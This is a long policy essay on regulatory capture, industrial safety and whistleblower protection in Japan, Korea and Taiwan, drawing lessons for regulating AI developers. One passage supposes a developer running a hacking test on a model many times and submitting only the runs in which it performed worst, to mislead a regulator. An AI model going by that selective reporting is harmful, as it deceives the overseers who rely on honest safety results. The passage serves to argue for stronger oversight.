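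The next morning the ferry turned sharply, its badly secured cargo slid to one side, and it capsized. Investigators argued for years over why it had turned, and some would not rule out a collision. In 2024 a maritime tribunal attributed the disaster to problems with the ship itself, including a steering fault and poor stability. Many more people died because the crew had told passengers to stay where they were. In 2018 a Seoul court held the state partly liable because of a Coast Guard captain's failures during the rescue.

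The ministry had close personal ties to both bodies. Korean newspapers reported that ten of the shipping association's twelve chairmen and eight of the Register's eleven were former senior officials. Joo Sung-ho, a former vice-minister for maritime affairs, headed the association when the ferry sank.

Korean law barred former officials for two years from jobs related to their old duties, but it exempted associations that did work for the state. Because the ministry had delegated inspections to such associations, its retiring officials could still take jobs there. After the disaster, the National Assembly removed this exemption and extended the ban to three years.

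### What does a retirement job buy?

Koreans call such networks *gwanpia*, from their words for bureaucrat and mafia. The Japanese equivalent is *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven", in which retiring officials take jobs in industries their ministry oversaw. METI found that 68 of its former officials had joined power companies over 50 years. Toru Ishida, who led METI's energy agency until 2010, became an adviser to TEPCO two months before the accident and resigned the month after it. The Washington Times reported that Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman, said such moves should not happen, whether or not they were legal.

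Senior officials in Japan and Korea have often retired in their fifties, when younger colleagues rose above them, and then needed a second career. They can offer a company an understanding of the rules, friends in the ministry and early warning of the ministry's plans. The company may also hope that inspectors will hesitate to embarrass their former boss, even if nobody has agreed on a favour in advance. Japanese ministries also used to help arrange these jobs, so an official who angered a company could harm his colleagues' prospects as well as his own.

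As an invented example, suppose a company job after retirement would pay an official 90 million yen in total, and issuing a strict order while in office would lower his chance of getting it from 80% to 60%. The order would cost him 18 million yen on average. But if companies mainly want people who can find faults before an inspector does, the same order could improve his chances, and the prospect of the job would make him stricter.

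Researchers have found both effects. The Korea Development Institute, a state think tank, reported in 2019 that financial companies were about 16% less likely to face a penalty in the first three months after hiring a former official of the financial regulator. Their risk management did not measurably improve, which suggests they gained protection rather than expertise. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. This comes closer to showing how the prospect of a job affects officials' decisions.

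The best contrary evidence comes from the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, followed 336 of its lawyers through 284 cases. Those who later joined law firms that defended companies had generally pursued cases more aggressively, apparently to show their skill, though Washington-based lawyers showed some signs of leniency. Shive and Forster (2017) found that US financial firms took less risk after hiring former regulators.

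Horiuchi and Shimizu (2001) found that Japanese regional banks with retired finance ministry officials on their boards held less capital and later had more bad loans. The ministry may have sent officials to banks that were already weak, so the finding does not prove that their presence caused these problems.

The difference may lie in why employers hire each person. A lawyer wins a job by showing skill in public, while a retired vice-minister is hired mostly for his standing with former subordinates. If so, engineers who test AI models could improve their job prospects by finding serious faults, especially if they can publish their findings. The senior officials who decide whether to act on those faults would have more reason to be lenient.

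### What would have gone wrong anyway?

France is the best evidence that the dual mandate was not the only problem. In the 1980s, its nuclear safety office belonged to the industry ministry, and the state owned the power company, Électricité de France. Yet France, unlike Japan, required protection against long blackouts. A promoter can evidently impose costly safety measures, at least where the state has strong technical staff and has not told the public that a severe accident is impossible.

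In Japan, weak expertise and divided specialisms would probably have delayed the rules on severe accidents under any ministry. The size of the tsunami was partly bad luck, and the contrast with Onagawa suggests that TEPCO's choices mattered a great deal. The dual mandate most plausibly did harm after 2006, when NISA knew that a flood could cut off all power. NISA needed no new science to order TEPCO to finish its safety review on time, but the order would have disrupted plants that METI wanted to keep running and required officials to admit that they had promised too much.

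Nobody had told the inspectors the Sewol's cargo limit, so many honest inspectors would have failed to enforce it. But even without knowing the limit, an inspector could have refused a form with no cargo figure on it. Refusing would have delayed a departure and annoyed a company that belonged to the association he worked for. The Coast Guard supervised the inspectors and might have corrected this, but it lacked the information it needed to catch their mistakes.

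The industry association that runs Korea's help desk for the AI Basic Act has much less power, because it gives advice and cannot clear a model for release. MSIT would come closer to repeating the ferry arrangement if its own safety institute had too few staff to certify models and it let such an association do so instead.

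## How well were chip factories policed in Taiwan and Korea?

Chip companies resemble AI developers more closely than ferry operators or power companies do. They compete with foreign rivals, keep their methods secret, and matter so much to their governments that officials can see a delay as a national loss. Their factories also use hundreds of chemicals, some of which can poison workers or rivers.

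### The state as founder and landlord

Taiwan's government created much of the island's chip industry. The Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a state-backed laboratory, licensed chip technology from the American company RCA in 1976 and later turned its own production lines into companies. ITRI's president, Morris Chang, founded TSMC in 1987 to make chips that other companies designed. The government put up just under half the capital, and the Dutch company Philips put up a little over a quarter. The government has since sold most of its shares, but its National Development Fund still owns about 6% of TSMC and has a seat on the board.

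In the worked example of a regulator with a stake, a 6% stake would make little difference. In Taiwan, political credit matters more than the stake, because semiconductors account for about 40% of the country's exports.

The state is also the industry's landlord. Many chip factories stand in science parks that once belonged to the National Science Council and now belong to its successor, NSTC, the authority under the AI Basic Act. A law quoted by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, gives the Central Taiwan Science Park's administration a dual mandate. The office must attract investors, help them find staff and certify their tax breaks, but it must also manage labour inspection, environmental protection and building control on the site.

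The park administration needs tenants. Lu (2014) argues in *Robbers Splitting Up the Spoils* that the government borrowed money to buy farmland for the parks, leased it to companies at a steep discount and left taxpayers with a loss of more than NT$120 billion. Lu wrote for Wild at Heart, an environmental group whose lawyers were suing the government, but it is hard to dispute that a half-empty park is a financial problem for the office that inspects it.

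The park administration promoted its own projects, but on paper it did not make the final decision on whether they were safe. A committee of Taiwan's Environmental Protection Administration (EPA) reviewed them, and at least two-thirds of its members had to be outside experts.

### Approval first, health evidence later

In 2006 the park administration asked the EPA to approve an expansion onto Cising Farm in Houli, near Taichung. The main tenant was AU Optronics, which makes flat panels, not chips. The government promoted both industries under one national programme, and one office recruited and supervised companies in both.

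MacFarquhar reports in *EIA decision casts a black cloud over Houli* that the committee approved the project on 30 June 2006 by ten votes to eight, and that two members announced they would resign. The committee's conditions included a limit of 750 tonnes a year on emissions of volatile organic compounds. The park administration also had to assess the risk to residents' health before the factories opened, and to abandon the project if it found long-term harm.

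That condition was less strict than it sounds, because it let construction begin before the health assessment was done. The park administration did not send the EPA an assessment until November 2008. By then, enforcing the condition would have meant telling a company that had already invested heavily to leave.

A lawyer on the committee testified that the vice-premier, Tsai Ing-wen, had telephoned him twice. The government said that she had asked only about progress and had not tried to influence the environmental standards. The Control Yuan nevertheless concluded that the cabinet had used its power to push the assessment along. It did not find that this pressure came from AU Optronics, so it would be hard to call it capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition.

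Six farmers sued, and in January 2008 the Taipei High Administrative Court cancelled the approval. The court noted that only one of the committee's 21 members was an expert on health risks, and that he had wanted a fuller assessment. The Supreme Administrative Court rejected the EPA's appeal in January 2010. No Taiwanese court had overturned an environmental assessment before.

### Who would stop the work?

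Construction continued, Tsai reported in March 2010 in *Rule of law endangered in development dispute*. According to a later court filing by the residents, the EPA had announced on 5 February that the competent authority should decide whether to halt the project. That authority was the National Science Council, which was promoting the project.

The EPA's legal argument was that the law forbade developers to start work before an assessment was complete, and this developer had started with an approval that was valid at the time (Taipei Times, 2010). Companies that had relied on their permits might also have claimed compensation. But the same law made a permit void if officials issued it before the assessment was complete. The journalist Chu Shu-chuan, who won a prize for her reporting on the dispute, asked how a permit could stay valid when the assessment it depended on no longer was.

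On 30 July 2010 the Taipei court ordered work to stop on the science park expansions at Houli and Erlin. The EPA appealed together with the science council and the park administration, which put the regulator on the same side as the developer whose project it had to judge. The council's deputy minister complained that the court had ignored lost jobs and companies' claims for compensation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Taiwanese Court Halts Science Park Work Because of Incomplete Impact Assessments* (2010).

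The EPA's committee approved a new assessment of Houli on 31 August, again without the fuller review. Two days later the top court ruled that work at Houli must stay suspended until a new assessment was ready, and lifted the halt at Erlin. The next day the premier announced that Houli could resume, Taipei Times reported. The farmers' victory had taken four years and held up the project, at least officially, for about five weeks.

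They sued again, and in 2013 the top court found that the EPA had also approved the second assessment too hastily. The two sides settled in August 2014. The EPA promised the fuller review, and the park administration agreed to examine the option of closing the site and restoring the land.

By then that option had become very expensive. The park administration estimated the losses from clearing the factories at NT$444.7 billion, or about $14 billion. Thirty years of farming would bring in about NT$3.9 billion. Much of the loss existed only because the state had kept building while the approval was in dispute, which shows that officials can make a safety order unaffordable by postponing it.

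The EPA approved the project for the third time in 2018, and in July 2022 the Taipei High Administrative Court cancelled that approval too. The park administration had left accidental leaks out of its emission figures and had not assessed three of the 21 possible carcinogens found in factory exhaust. It argued that those three made up only about 1% of carcinogenic emissions. The court replied that a small quantity proves little if the substance's potency is unknown. An AI developer would be making a similar mistake if it skipped testing a dangerous question because few users would ask it.

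The courts can be criticised too. The Control Yuan thought the judges had interfered too much in an expert decision, since the committee had considered health and made it a condition. It also blamed the EPA for publishing no technical rules on health assessments until April 2010. Judges can be poor at weighing scientific evidence, so one might worry about a court deciding whether an AI model is safe. That was less of a problem at Houli, because the judges objected mainly that evidence was missing, and recognising that takes little knowledge of chemistry.

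Courts have not always sided with residents. Residents lost a suit over the Erlin assessment in 2011, according to National Taiwan University College of Law's *Taipei High Administrative Court Ruled against the Residents in the EIA Case* (2024). A court revoked Erlin's development permit the following year, but the science council said the project would continue (Taipei Times, 2012). In March 2025 the Supreme Administrative Court let a chipmaker at the park's Taichung site change its list of chemicals, because an expert committee had reviewed the change and put the added cancer risk below one in a million. An earlier review of the same site had required the park administration to inspect the factories' use of chemicals and publish their emissions online.

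The close relationship has brought some benefits. TSMC warned the park administration that its waste could reach 2.5 million tonnes a year by 2030, and proposed a recycling centre inside the park. According to the park administration's entry for a sustainability award, the centre was expected to cut the waste sent outside the park from 150,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year. An award entry is not a neutral source, but the example is plausible. TSMC warned the administration early because the centre would also help it expand.

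### Nickel in a Kaohsiung river

In October 2013, Kaohsiung city inspectors found acidic wastewater running from a factory into a river that farmers used for irrigation. The wastewater contained about four times the legal limit of nickel. The factory belonged to ASE, the world's largest chip-packaging company, which seals finished chips in protective cases.

The legal maximum fine was NT$600,000, about $20,000. The city also publicly ordered ASE, an important company, to stop the production process that used nickel, and ASE did not get it running again for about a year.

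The financial and criminal penalties held up less well. The city demanded about NT$100 million more to recover what ASE had saved by not treating its waste properly, but a court cancelled that demand in 2016. A lower court convicted ASE and several employees, but an appeal court acquitted them all in 2015. The legislature meanwhile raised the maximum fine for such pollution to NT$20 million.

It probably helped that Kaohsiung's inspectors worked for a city government that owned no shares in ASE and whose voters lived beside the river. It probably also helped that the order stopped only one process at one factory, which cost far less than closing the site at Houli would have. The case suggests that an AI regulator would find it easier to suspend one dangerous feature than to withdraw a whole model, if the law gave it that choice.

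### Leukaemia at Samsung

Hwang Yu-mi began work at Samsung's Giheung chip factory in 2003, when she was 18. She dipped silicon wafers into chemical baths. Doctors diagnosed her with leukaemia in 2005, and she died in March 2007. Lee Sook-young, who had worked at the same station, had died of leukaemia in 2006.

Hwang's father, a taxi driver named Hwang Sang-ki, did not believe this was a coincidence. He applied to the state insurance scheme for workplace injuries and helped found a campaign group, known in English as SHARPs, which began collecting reports of other sick workers.

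The leukaemia cases at Samsung could well have been a coincidence. The company employed tens of thousands of young people, and a few would have developed the disease wherever they worked. Researchers had to compare chip workers with other people to find out whether the number of cases was unusually high.

Hye-Eun Lee and colleagues at the state's occupational safety agency did this in 2011, using records on more than 100,000 workers at eight chip factories. They found ten new cases of leukaemia among the women, 1.28 times the number expected from rates in the general population. With so few cases, the true ratio could plausibly have been between 0.61 and 2.36, so the study neither established nor ruled out a higher risk. The result was clearer for non-Hodgkin lymphoma, another blood cancer, where the women had 2.31 times the expected number of cases, with a plausible range of 1.23 to 3.95.

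The agency published a larger study in 2019, covering about 200,000 workers at six companies. It compared the women with the general population and with other employed people. The second comparison is fairer because the general population includes people who are too ill to work.

| Risk for women in chip factories | Compared with the general population | Compared with all workers |
|---|---|---|
| Developing leukaemia | 1.19 times | 1.55 times |
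| Dying of leukaemia | 1.71 times | 2.30 times |
| Developing non-Hodgkin lymphoma | 1.71 times | 1.92 times |
| Dying of non-Hodgkin lymphoma | 2.52 times | 3.68 times |

The agency concluded that working conditions had probably contributed to the workers' cancers. It could not say which chemical was responsible, because nobody had kept good records of what workers had breathed in earlier years. Samsung had hired the American consultancy Environ, which reported in 2011 that it found no link between the factories it studied and the cancers.

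### What must a sick worker prove?

Even when a job causes disease, it can be almost impossible to prove that it caused a particular worker's illness. Suppose that chip workers are 1.55 times as likely as other workers to develop leukaemia, and that their jobs account for the whole difference. Of every 155 cases among chip workers, 100 would have happened anyway and the jobs caused the other 55, or about 35%. If nobody can tell which cases those are, a court that required each worker to show that the job more likely than not caused the illness would reject every claim, because the chance in each case is only 35%.

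The insurance scheme rejected Hwang's claim in 2009. Her father and other families went to court, where Samsung joined the case on the scheme's side. In 2011 the Seoul Administrative Court ruled for the families of Hwang and Lee Sook-young. It held that they did not need scientific certainty if the circumstances made a link likely. It rejected three other claims because it saw too little evidence of exposure. An appeal court upheld the two awards in 2014, seven years after Hwang's death.

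In 2017 the Supreme Court went further, ruling that judges should count missing information in the worker's favour when the employer had refused to cooperate or officials had failed to investigate properly. The case involved a former worker at a Samsung display factory who had developed multiple sclerosis. The company and the authorities had not released full information about the chemicals there.

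This gives companies a reason to measure carefully, because missing records help the claimant. If missing records defeated a claim, companies would do better to keep few and share none. A hospital suing an AI developer after an attack would face much the same difficulty as the workers, since only the developer would know how its model had performed in tests. An AI law could adopt the Supreme Court's approach.

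Samsung apologised in 2014 but rejected a mediator's proposal for an independent compensation fund and set up its own scheme. Campaigners camped outside its offices for more than 1,000 days. In November 2018 the company accepted a new mediated settlement, admitted that it had not managed health risks well enough, and agreed to pay up to 150 million won per person. Workers did not have to prove what had made them ill. The settlement covered people who had worked on Samsung's chip or display lines for at least a year since 1984.

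### Who may read a safety report?

Korean employers must regularly measure harmful substances in their workplaces and send the results to the labour ministry. Sick workers wanted these reports as evidence, but Samsung objected that they contained trade secrets. In 2016 the Associated Press found that the authorities had repeatedly withheld such information at Samsung's request.

In February 2018 the Daejeon High Court ordered the labour ministry to release the reports on Samsung's Onyang factory to the family of a worker who had died of leukaemia. The court considered the information important to people's health. The ministry accepted the ruling and prepared to release reports on other Samsung factories too.

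Samsung then turned to the industry ministry, which promotes the chip business and decides what counts as "national core technology". That April a panel of the ministry's experts found that parts of the reports counted as such technology. An appeals commission and a court blocked their release within days. In August 2019 the National Assembly amended the law on industrial technology with no votes against. Public bodies may now release information about national core technology only if this would not harm national security or the economy. The law also punishes people who obtain industrial secrets lawfully, for example through a lawsuit, and then use them for another purpose.

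Samsung's concern was reasonable. The reports named manufacturing steps and the chemicals used in each, and an expert at a Chinese competitor might have learned something from them. Chips made up about a fifth of Korea's exports. Anyone, not just a bereaved family, could have requested the reports under the freedom of information law.

But a competitor cannot learn how to make a memory chip from a reading of how much benzene was in the air. A worker needs the process names and locations to know which reading applies to her, and those are the details Samsung wanted to hide. A court could let her doctor and lawyer read the full report under a duty of confidentiality, which would protect the secret and still give her evidence.

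Labour inspectors still had the full reports, the insurance scheme could investigate claims, and judges could examine documents in private. Since 2021 companies have also needed official approval to leave a hazardous ingredient off a chemical's safety sheet on grounds of secrecy. But the 2019 law made it harder for the public to find out whether these officials were doing their jobs.

AI test results also need some secrecy, because their details might help an attacker. But in Korea's chip industry, the ministry that promoted the companies could overrule the ministry responsible for workers' health. If MSIT could classify the safety results of a model it had invested in, it could keep them secret without overruling another ministry.

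### Who forced the changes?

Residents and bereaved families began most of these cases and won their first victories in court, but the process was slow. Judges also relied on others to enforce their orders, which is why Samsung's workers gained more from a settlement the company had signed than Houli's farmers did from winning in the top court. Journalists kept the disputes in the news, and bad publicity probably did as much as the law to get Samsung to negotiate.

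Foreign customers provided only limited oversight of chip factories. Apple banned benzene and another solvent from the final assembly of its products in 2014, after campaigners had criticised conditions at its Chinese suppliers, but the ban did not cover the factories that made the chips. AI developers' customers may be more demanding, since a hospital that buys an unsafe model puts itself at risk, whereas phone buyers are not exposed to the chemicals used in chip factories.

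Regulators acted after visible accidents. After hydrofluoric acid leaked at Samsung's Hwaseong factory in January 2013 and killed a contractor's employee, labour inspectors found nearly 2,000 violations of safety law. The fines totalled about 250 million won, which was trivial for Samsung. Inspectors could presumably have found many of the violations before the accident.

Governments have been much tougher when someone threatened the industry's technology. In February 2025 a Seoul trial court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip secrets to a Chinese company. That August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people under the National Security Act over the secrets of TSMC's newest process, and sought up to 14 years for one of them. One would expect heavier sentences for deliberate crimes than for poor ventilation. The prosecutions also served the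 companies' interests, so they are weak evidence that a government would restrain a national champion.

Taiwan's export and investment controls are better evidence. For years the government stopped its chipmakers from building factories in China because officials thought the plans endangered national security. When it relented, it made them keep their most advanced technology at home. TSMC and its rivals gave up profitable opportunities as a result. The state could therefore refuse even TSMC, which it had founded, as long as the danger was to the nation and not just to people living near the factories.

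A model that can break into hospital networks belongs in both categories. Officials who saw it as a weapon might restrict it as firmly as Taiwan restricted its chip technology. But they would most likely use export controls, which would not protect a Korean or Taiwanese hospital from an attacker who bought access within the country.

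## Do insiders report dangers, and what happens to them?

Samsung's sick chip workers struggled to prove their claims partly because the company held the records of what they had breathed. Regulators of technical firms have a similar problem. An inspector can't tell from a favorable test report that somebody left out a worse one, though the company's engineers and contractors often can.

Insiders are unlikely to report dangers unless the law names someone they may give confidential documents to. That person must keep their names secret and have the power and the will to act. If the company identifies the insiders anyway, they need protection within months, because few people can go without pay for years. Some will also want a reward, or at least assurance that reporting won't ruin them. When the state owns a stake in the company, the main risk is that the person who receives the reports will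 be less willing to act on them.

### The inspector who signed his letter

Kei Sugaoka, a Japanese-American nuclear inspector, had worked for General Electric at Fukushima Daiichi. In July 2000 he wrote to MITI, the ministry that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave his real name and address. He believed that TEPCO, the plant's operator, was hiding cracks in a steam dryer, the part of a reactor that removes water droplets from the steam. His allegations included falsified inspection records and a video edited to conceal repairs, according to a newsletter from NIRS, an American anti-nuclear group.

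MITI telephoned TEPCO the day after the date of the letter. TEPCO quickly replied that it could not confirm the problem, and a government inspection that September found nothing. On 25 December officials asked TEPCO to look again. They enclosed documents bearing the informant's signature and notes of conversations that included his name, according to unnamed sources in The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002). The government had maintained that it was giving priority to protecting his identity. According to The New York Times' *Culture of Complicity Tied to Stricken Nuclear Plant* (2011), the disclosure effectively blackballed him.

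Officials had to question TEPCO eventually because it held many of the records, but GE had carried out the inspections and had copies. A source in Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal* said that the ministry did not contact GE about the allegations until November 2001. After GE began to look, it warned TEPCO in May 2002 of 24 more possible irregularities, according to TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events*, and the total eventually reached 29. NISA, by then the nuclear regulator, published them on 29 August 2002, almost 26 months after the letter. Four days later, TEPCO announced that its chairman and president would resign.

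NISA said at first that none of the 29 cases seriously affected safety, a day after TEPCO gave it a safety analysis with the same conclusion. Two weeks later NISA found that six of the cases might have breached technical requirements. In October about ten employees of TEPCO and Hitachi admitted to manipulating tests and submitting false reports, and one reactor faced a one-year suspension, according to The Japan Times' *Tepco reactor faces one-year suspension* (2002).

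Sugaoka's letter led to the discovery of far more than he had reported. The officials who passed on his name may have been careless rather than corrupt, but either way, an engineer who followed the case would have learned that people who report dangers can have their names passed on.

### The discarded waves at Hamaoka

Japan has had a separate nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), since 2012. In 2014 and 2015 Chubu Electric asked the NRA to review two reactors at its Hamaoka plant, which stands where scientists expect a very large earthquake. The company had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might experience. It told the NRA that it had generated 20 sets of seismic waves under different assumptions and chosen the set closest to the average.

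According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), employees had in fact first picked the wave they wanted and then selected 19 others that made it look average. An official who checked the 20 waves would have found that the chosen one was closest to their average, and would have needed to see the discarded waves to detect the fraud. An AI developer could do the same by running a hacking test a hundred times and submitting only the 20 runs in which the model did worst.

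The NRA's inquiry reportedly began with a whistleblower's tip in early 2025. In January 2026 Chubu Electric admitted that it might have understated the earthquake risk. A committee of outside lawyers reported in September that at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments involved improper practices. Employees had felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate the data, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The president and chairman resigned, and the company withdrew its applications to restart the Hamaoka units. It submitted an improvement plan in November, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

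This went much faster than the TEPCO case, but the manipulation had continued for years, and several employees must have known about it. A separate regulator can probably make better use of a tip, but it still depends on someone to send one.

### Hyundai's engineer in Seoul and Washington

Kim Gwang-ho had worked at Hyundai for more than two decades when he joined the team that decided on recalls. In 2015 the company recalled about half a million Sonatas in the United States because a manufacturing flaw could make their engines stall. Kim concluded from an internal report that the engine's design was also at fault and that the defect therefore affected more models, including cars in Korea. He says he raised the matter with colleagues first.

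In 2016 he flew to Washington and gave the American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), 250 pages of internal documents on this defect and nine others. He then told Korean regulators and some journalists. Hyundai denied wrongdoing and dismissed him that November for allegedly leaking trade secrets to the media.

Korean officials acted on Kim's information. In May 2017, within about a year of his report, the transport ministry overruled Hyundai, one of the country's largest companies, on a matter of safety. It issued a rare compulsory order, and Hyundai and its affiliate Kia recalled another 240,000 vehicles. By then Hyundai had reinstated Kim after a government body ruled in his favour under the whistleblower law, though the company was disputing the decision, Taipei Times reported.

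Kim still suffered for his report. He said in *Hyundai Motor whistleblower receives $24 million, plans to help others speak up* (Reuters, 2021) that he had lost his job and his ties with long-time colleagues because of it. A ruling that reinstates an engineer can't restore his colleagues' trust. Kim also complained that people who had tried to cover up the recalls were still executives in the group.

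Kim fared far better in the United States. In November 2020 Hyundai and Kia agreed to penalties of $210 million for recalling 1.6 million vehicles too late and reporting inaccurately to the regulator, NHTSA. They paid $81 million of this in cash. American law allows an informant up to 30% of the money collected, and NHTSA gave Kim the full share, about $24.3 million. He had learned of the reward programme in a training course at Hyundai, and he told Reuters that the compensation he expected in America outweighed his sacrifice in Korea.

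The American award was worth 28.9 billion won, about 145 times the most that Korea's own law allowed for a report that served the public interest but recovered no public money. That limit was 200 million won, according to UNODC's *Republic of Korea whistle-blower reward programme*. The head of Korea's Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission (ACRC), which protects and rewards whistleblowers, later called Kim's treatment and rewards insufficient, according to Moon's *Hyundai Engine Defect Whistleblower Instructor Kim Kwang-ho "Reported for Customer-First Value"*.

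In 2007, Samsung's former chief lawyer, Kim Yong-chul, accused the company of bribing prosecutors. He therefore distrusted the Korean authorities, and he had no foreign regulator to turn to, so he took his claims to a group of Catholic priests, who made them public. A special prosecutor found about 4.5 trillion won of the chairman's wealth in accounts under other people's names, but did not substantiate the bribery claim. When Kim published a book about Samsung in 2010, major newspapers refused to advertise it.

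### Three whistleblower laws

| | Korea | Japan | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since September 2011 | Since 2006; latest amendment since 1 December 2026 | Since July 2025 |
| Whom it protects | Anyone who makes a qualifying report | Employees, company officers, recent leavers and, under the amendment, freelancers | Staff of government bodies, state enterprises and organisations the government controls |
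| What they can report | Violations of listed laws, 497 of them in November 2025 | Offences under several hundred listed laws | Corruption, serious mismanagement, and specific dangers to public health or safety |
| Where | Employer, supervising agency, police, prosecutors or ACRC | Employer, an authority with power to act or, under stricter conditions, the press | Employer, supervising authority, prosecutors, police or the Control Yuan |
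| Penalties | Up to 3 years in prison for retaliation, 5 for revealing the person's identity | Up to 6 months in prison for retaliation, and up to 30 million yen for the company | Fines for retaliation |
| Rewards | A share of money recovered, or a smaller discretionary award | None | Only under other laws |

Korea's law is the strongest of the three on paper. If an employer dismisses or demotes someone within two years of a report, the law presumes retaliation. According to ACRC's 2023 commentary on the act, the Seoul High Court requires an employer rebutting this presumption to show that it would have had a clear reason to act even if none of the events surrounding the report had happened. Japan's amendment creates a similar presumption, but only for one year and only for dismissal and disciplinary action. A Japanese company that moves an engineer to a dull job after a report might still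 break the law, but the engineer would have to prove that the company did it because of the report.

Both countries rely on lists of statutes. This gives companies some certainty about what employees may disclose, but an engineer has to work out which law a danger violates before knowing whether it is safe to report. Korea's list grew from 180 laws in 2011 to 471 by 2023, so lawmakers evidently kept finding gaps. ACRC's *Whistleblower Protection Practice in the Republic of Korea* (2025) gives a figure of 497, but it was presented two months before the AI Basic Act took effect, so it does not show whether that act is on the list.

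Japan's whistleblower law protects employees who report conduct that is a crime or carries an administrative fine, or that could justify an order backed by such a penalty. Ignoring the AI Promotion Act doesn't qualify, because the act has no penalties. The government's planned amendment would probably change this if officials also added the act to the list of laws that whistleblower protection covers. An engineer could then safely report neglect serious enough to justify a safety order, even before the company had disobeyed one.

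Taiwan's law covers specific dangers to public safety, which avoids the problem of lists, but it leaves out most of the people who might see such dangers. It does not reach TSMC or the AI start-ups in which the National Development Fund holds small stakes, because a minority shareholding does not give the government control of a company. It probably protects people in government laboratories who work on TAIDE, the state's language model. Protection is therefore weakest in private companies, where Taiwan's AI industry is most likely to build something powerful.

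### How well does protection work in Korea?

Koreans made 16,253 reports of corruption and violations of the public interest between January 2024 and August 2026, but the commission granted only about 6% of requests for protection, according to 박 (2026), in *[단독] 부패·공익신고 늘지만 보호 신청 인용은 6% 남짓…80%는 '종결'*. Some applicants may not have made a report the law covers, and others may have settled with their employers, so the low rate doesn't prove that officials deny protection to people who deserve it. Still, an engineer who saw that figure would hesitate to report a danger.

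Whistleblower protection cases rose from 169 in 2021 to 639 in 2025 (김, 2026, *부패·공익신고자 신변보호 요청, 최근 9개월간 108건*). The law gives the commission 90 days to deal with a case, but it exceeded that limit in 106 cases in 2025, and one case took 942 days. Requests for physical protection, such as police patrols, rose from 13 to 93 a year between 2021 and 2025, and there were 108 in the first nine months of 2026.

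Someone who reports a company to a ministry has to apply separately to ACRC for protection, and dealing with a second agency increases the risk of exposure. The National Assembly's research service found that the complex procedure, poor information and fear of exposure discourage people from applying, according to 정 (2026), *복기왕 국회의원, 공익신고 뒤 '혼자 버티는 구조' 바꾼다*. In February 2026, the lawmaker Bok Ki-wang introduced a bill that would automatically link the report to the application for protection.

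### Does money persuade people to report?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors or the financial regulator. They exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where informants can often claim part of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost important responsibilities.

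Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) give better evidence. They found that larger expected payments under the same American law led to more whistleblower lawsuits, and that a greater share of these lawsuits settled. If the money had mainly attracted baseless claims, that share would probably have fallen.

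An ACRC brief from April 2026 gives higher shares, citing a *Speak Up Report* in which whistleblowing exposed 80% of embezzlement of public funds and 76.4% of fraud and false accounting. These figures count only discovered wrongdoing, and they concern money rather than safety. The brief also reports that 37.5% of Irish whistleblowers had experienced retaliation.

Financial protection seems to matter for safety reports in particular. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that American workers made more complaints about workplace safety when their states raised unemployment benefits. The workers weren't paid to complain, but higher benefits meant they would lose less income if they lost their jobs.

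Rewards can also backfire. In Feldman and Lobel's survey experiments (2010), with more than 2,000 participants, a small payment sometimes made people less willing to report than no payment did, apparently because they came to see reporting as a poorly paid service rather than a moral duty. Rewarding employees with a share of the penalty can also tempt them to wait until the violation has grown. That would be a serious flaw in AI safety, where the most useful reports come before anyone is hurt. A fixed award for revealing a hidden danger would remove this incentive to wait.

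Korea is putting much more money into rewards for whistleblowers. The government has settled on a fund of about 260 billion won for 2027 and plans to remove the caps on rewards for exposing share manipulation, cartels and tax evasion that year, according to 이데일리's *내년 신설 '포상금 저수지' 공익신고장려기금 2600억원 확정* (2026). In February the Financial Services Commission (2026) proposed ending its own caps for market manipulation and accounting fraud. ACRC told the government in July that it would replace a 3 billion won cap on rewards for anti-corruption reports with a 30% share and seek a general law on whistleblower protection, according to the law firm Shin & Kim (2026).

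A reward set as a percentage of the fine does little for AI safety, because 30% of the AI Basic Act's maximum fine would be only 9 million won, or about $6,600. Suppose an engineer earns 150 million won a year, has 15 years left to work, and faces a 40% chance of permanently losing half of that income by reporting. The expected loss is 450 million won, and the reward would cover 2% of it. A discretionary award might help more. In January 2024, ACRC was working to raise a ceiling on rewards to 500 million won, according to The Asia Business Daily, but an engineer could not count on receiving that much.

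### What could an AI engineer lawfully report?

Suppose an engineer at Korea's planned frontier company finds that its model can help an amateur break into a hospital's network, and a manager leaves the result out of the company's report to MSIT. The engineer could probably report the omission if the model is large enough for the AI Basic Act's strictest duties and the 2011 whistleblower law lists that act among the laws it covers. The whistleblower law applies to crimes, as well as to conduct that can lead to certain administrative measures, which may include MSIT's corrective orders. According to Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2025* (2025), handing over the test records would not break the engineer's duty of confidentiality.

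The engineer could go to MSIT or to ACRC. ACRC is the safer choice, because it has no plans to invest in the company and accepts reports from a lawyer who withholds the client's name. That would protect the engineer from what happened to Sugaoka, unless only two or three people had seen the test. But ACRC normally passes a report to the authority responsible, which in this case is MSIT, the company's backer. Going to the AI Safety Institute would not avoid this problem, because it depends on MSIT too.

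If the AI Basic Act is not on the list, or the model is too small, the engineer would have to find another violation, perhaps a false claim on public funds. Korea protects people who report such claims, and in August 2026 the cabinet approved a bill with harsher penalties for retaliating against them. Moon's *Anti-Corruption Commission* reports that ACRC has already paid 40 million won to someone who reported a company for passing off an existing product as new to obtain research funds. An engineer could use this route if the developer had lied about safety to get its GPUs or investment, but only if safety had been a condition of that support. This is another reason for MSIT to write definite safety conditions into the investment contract.

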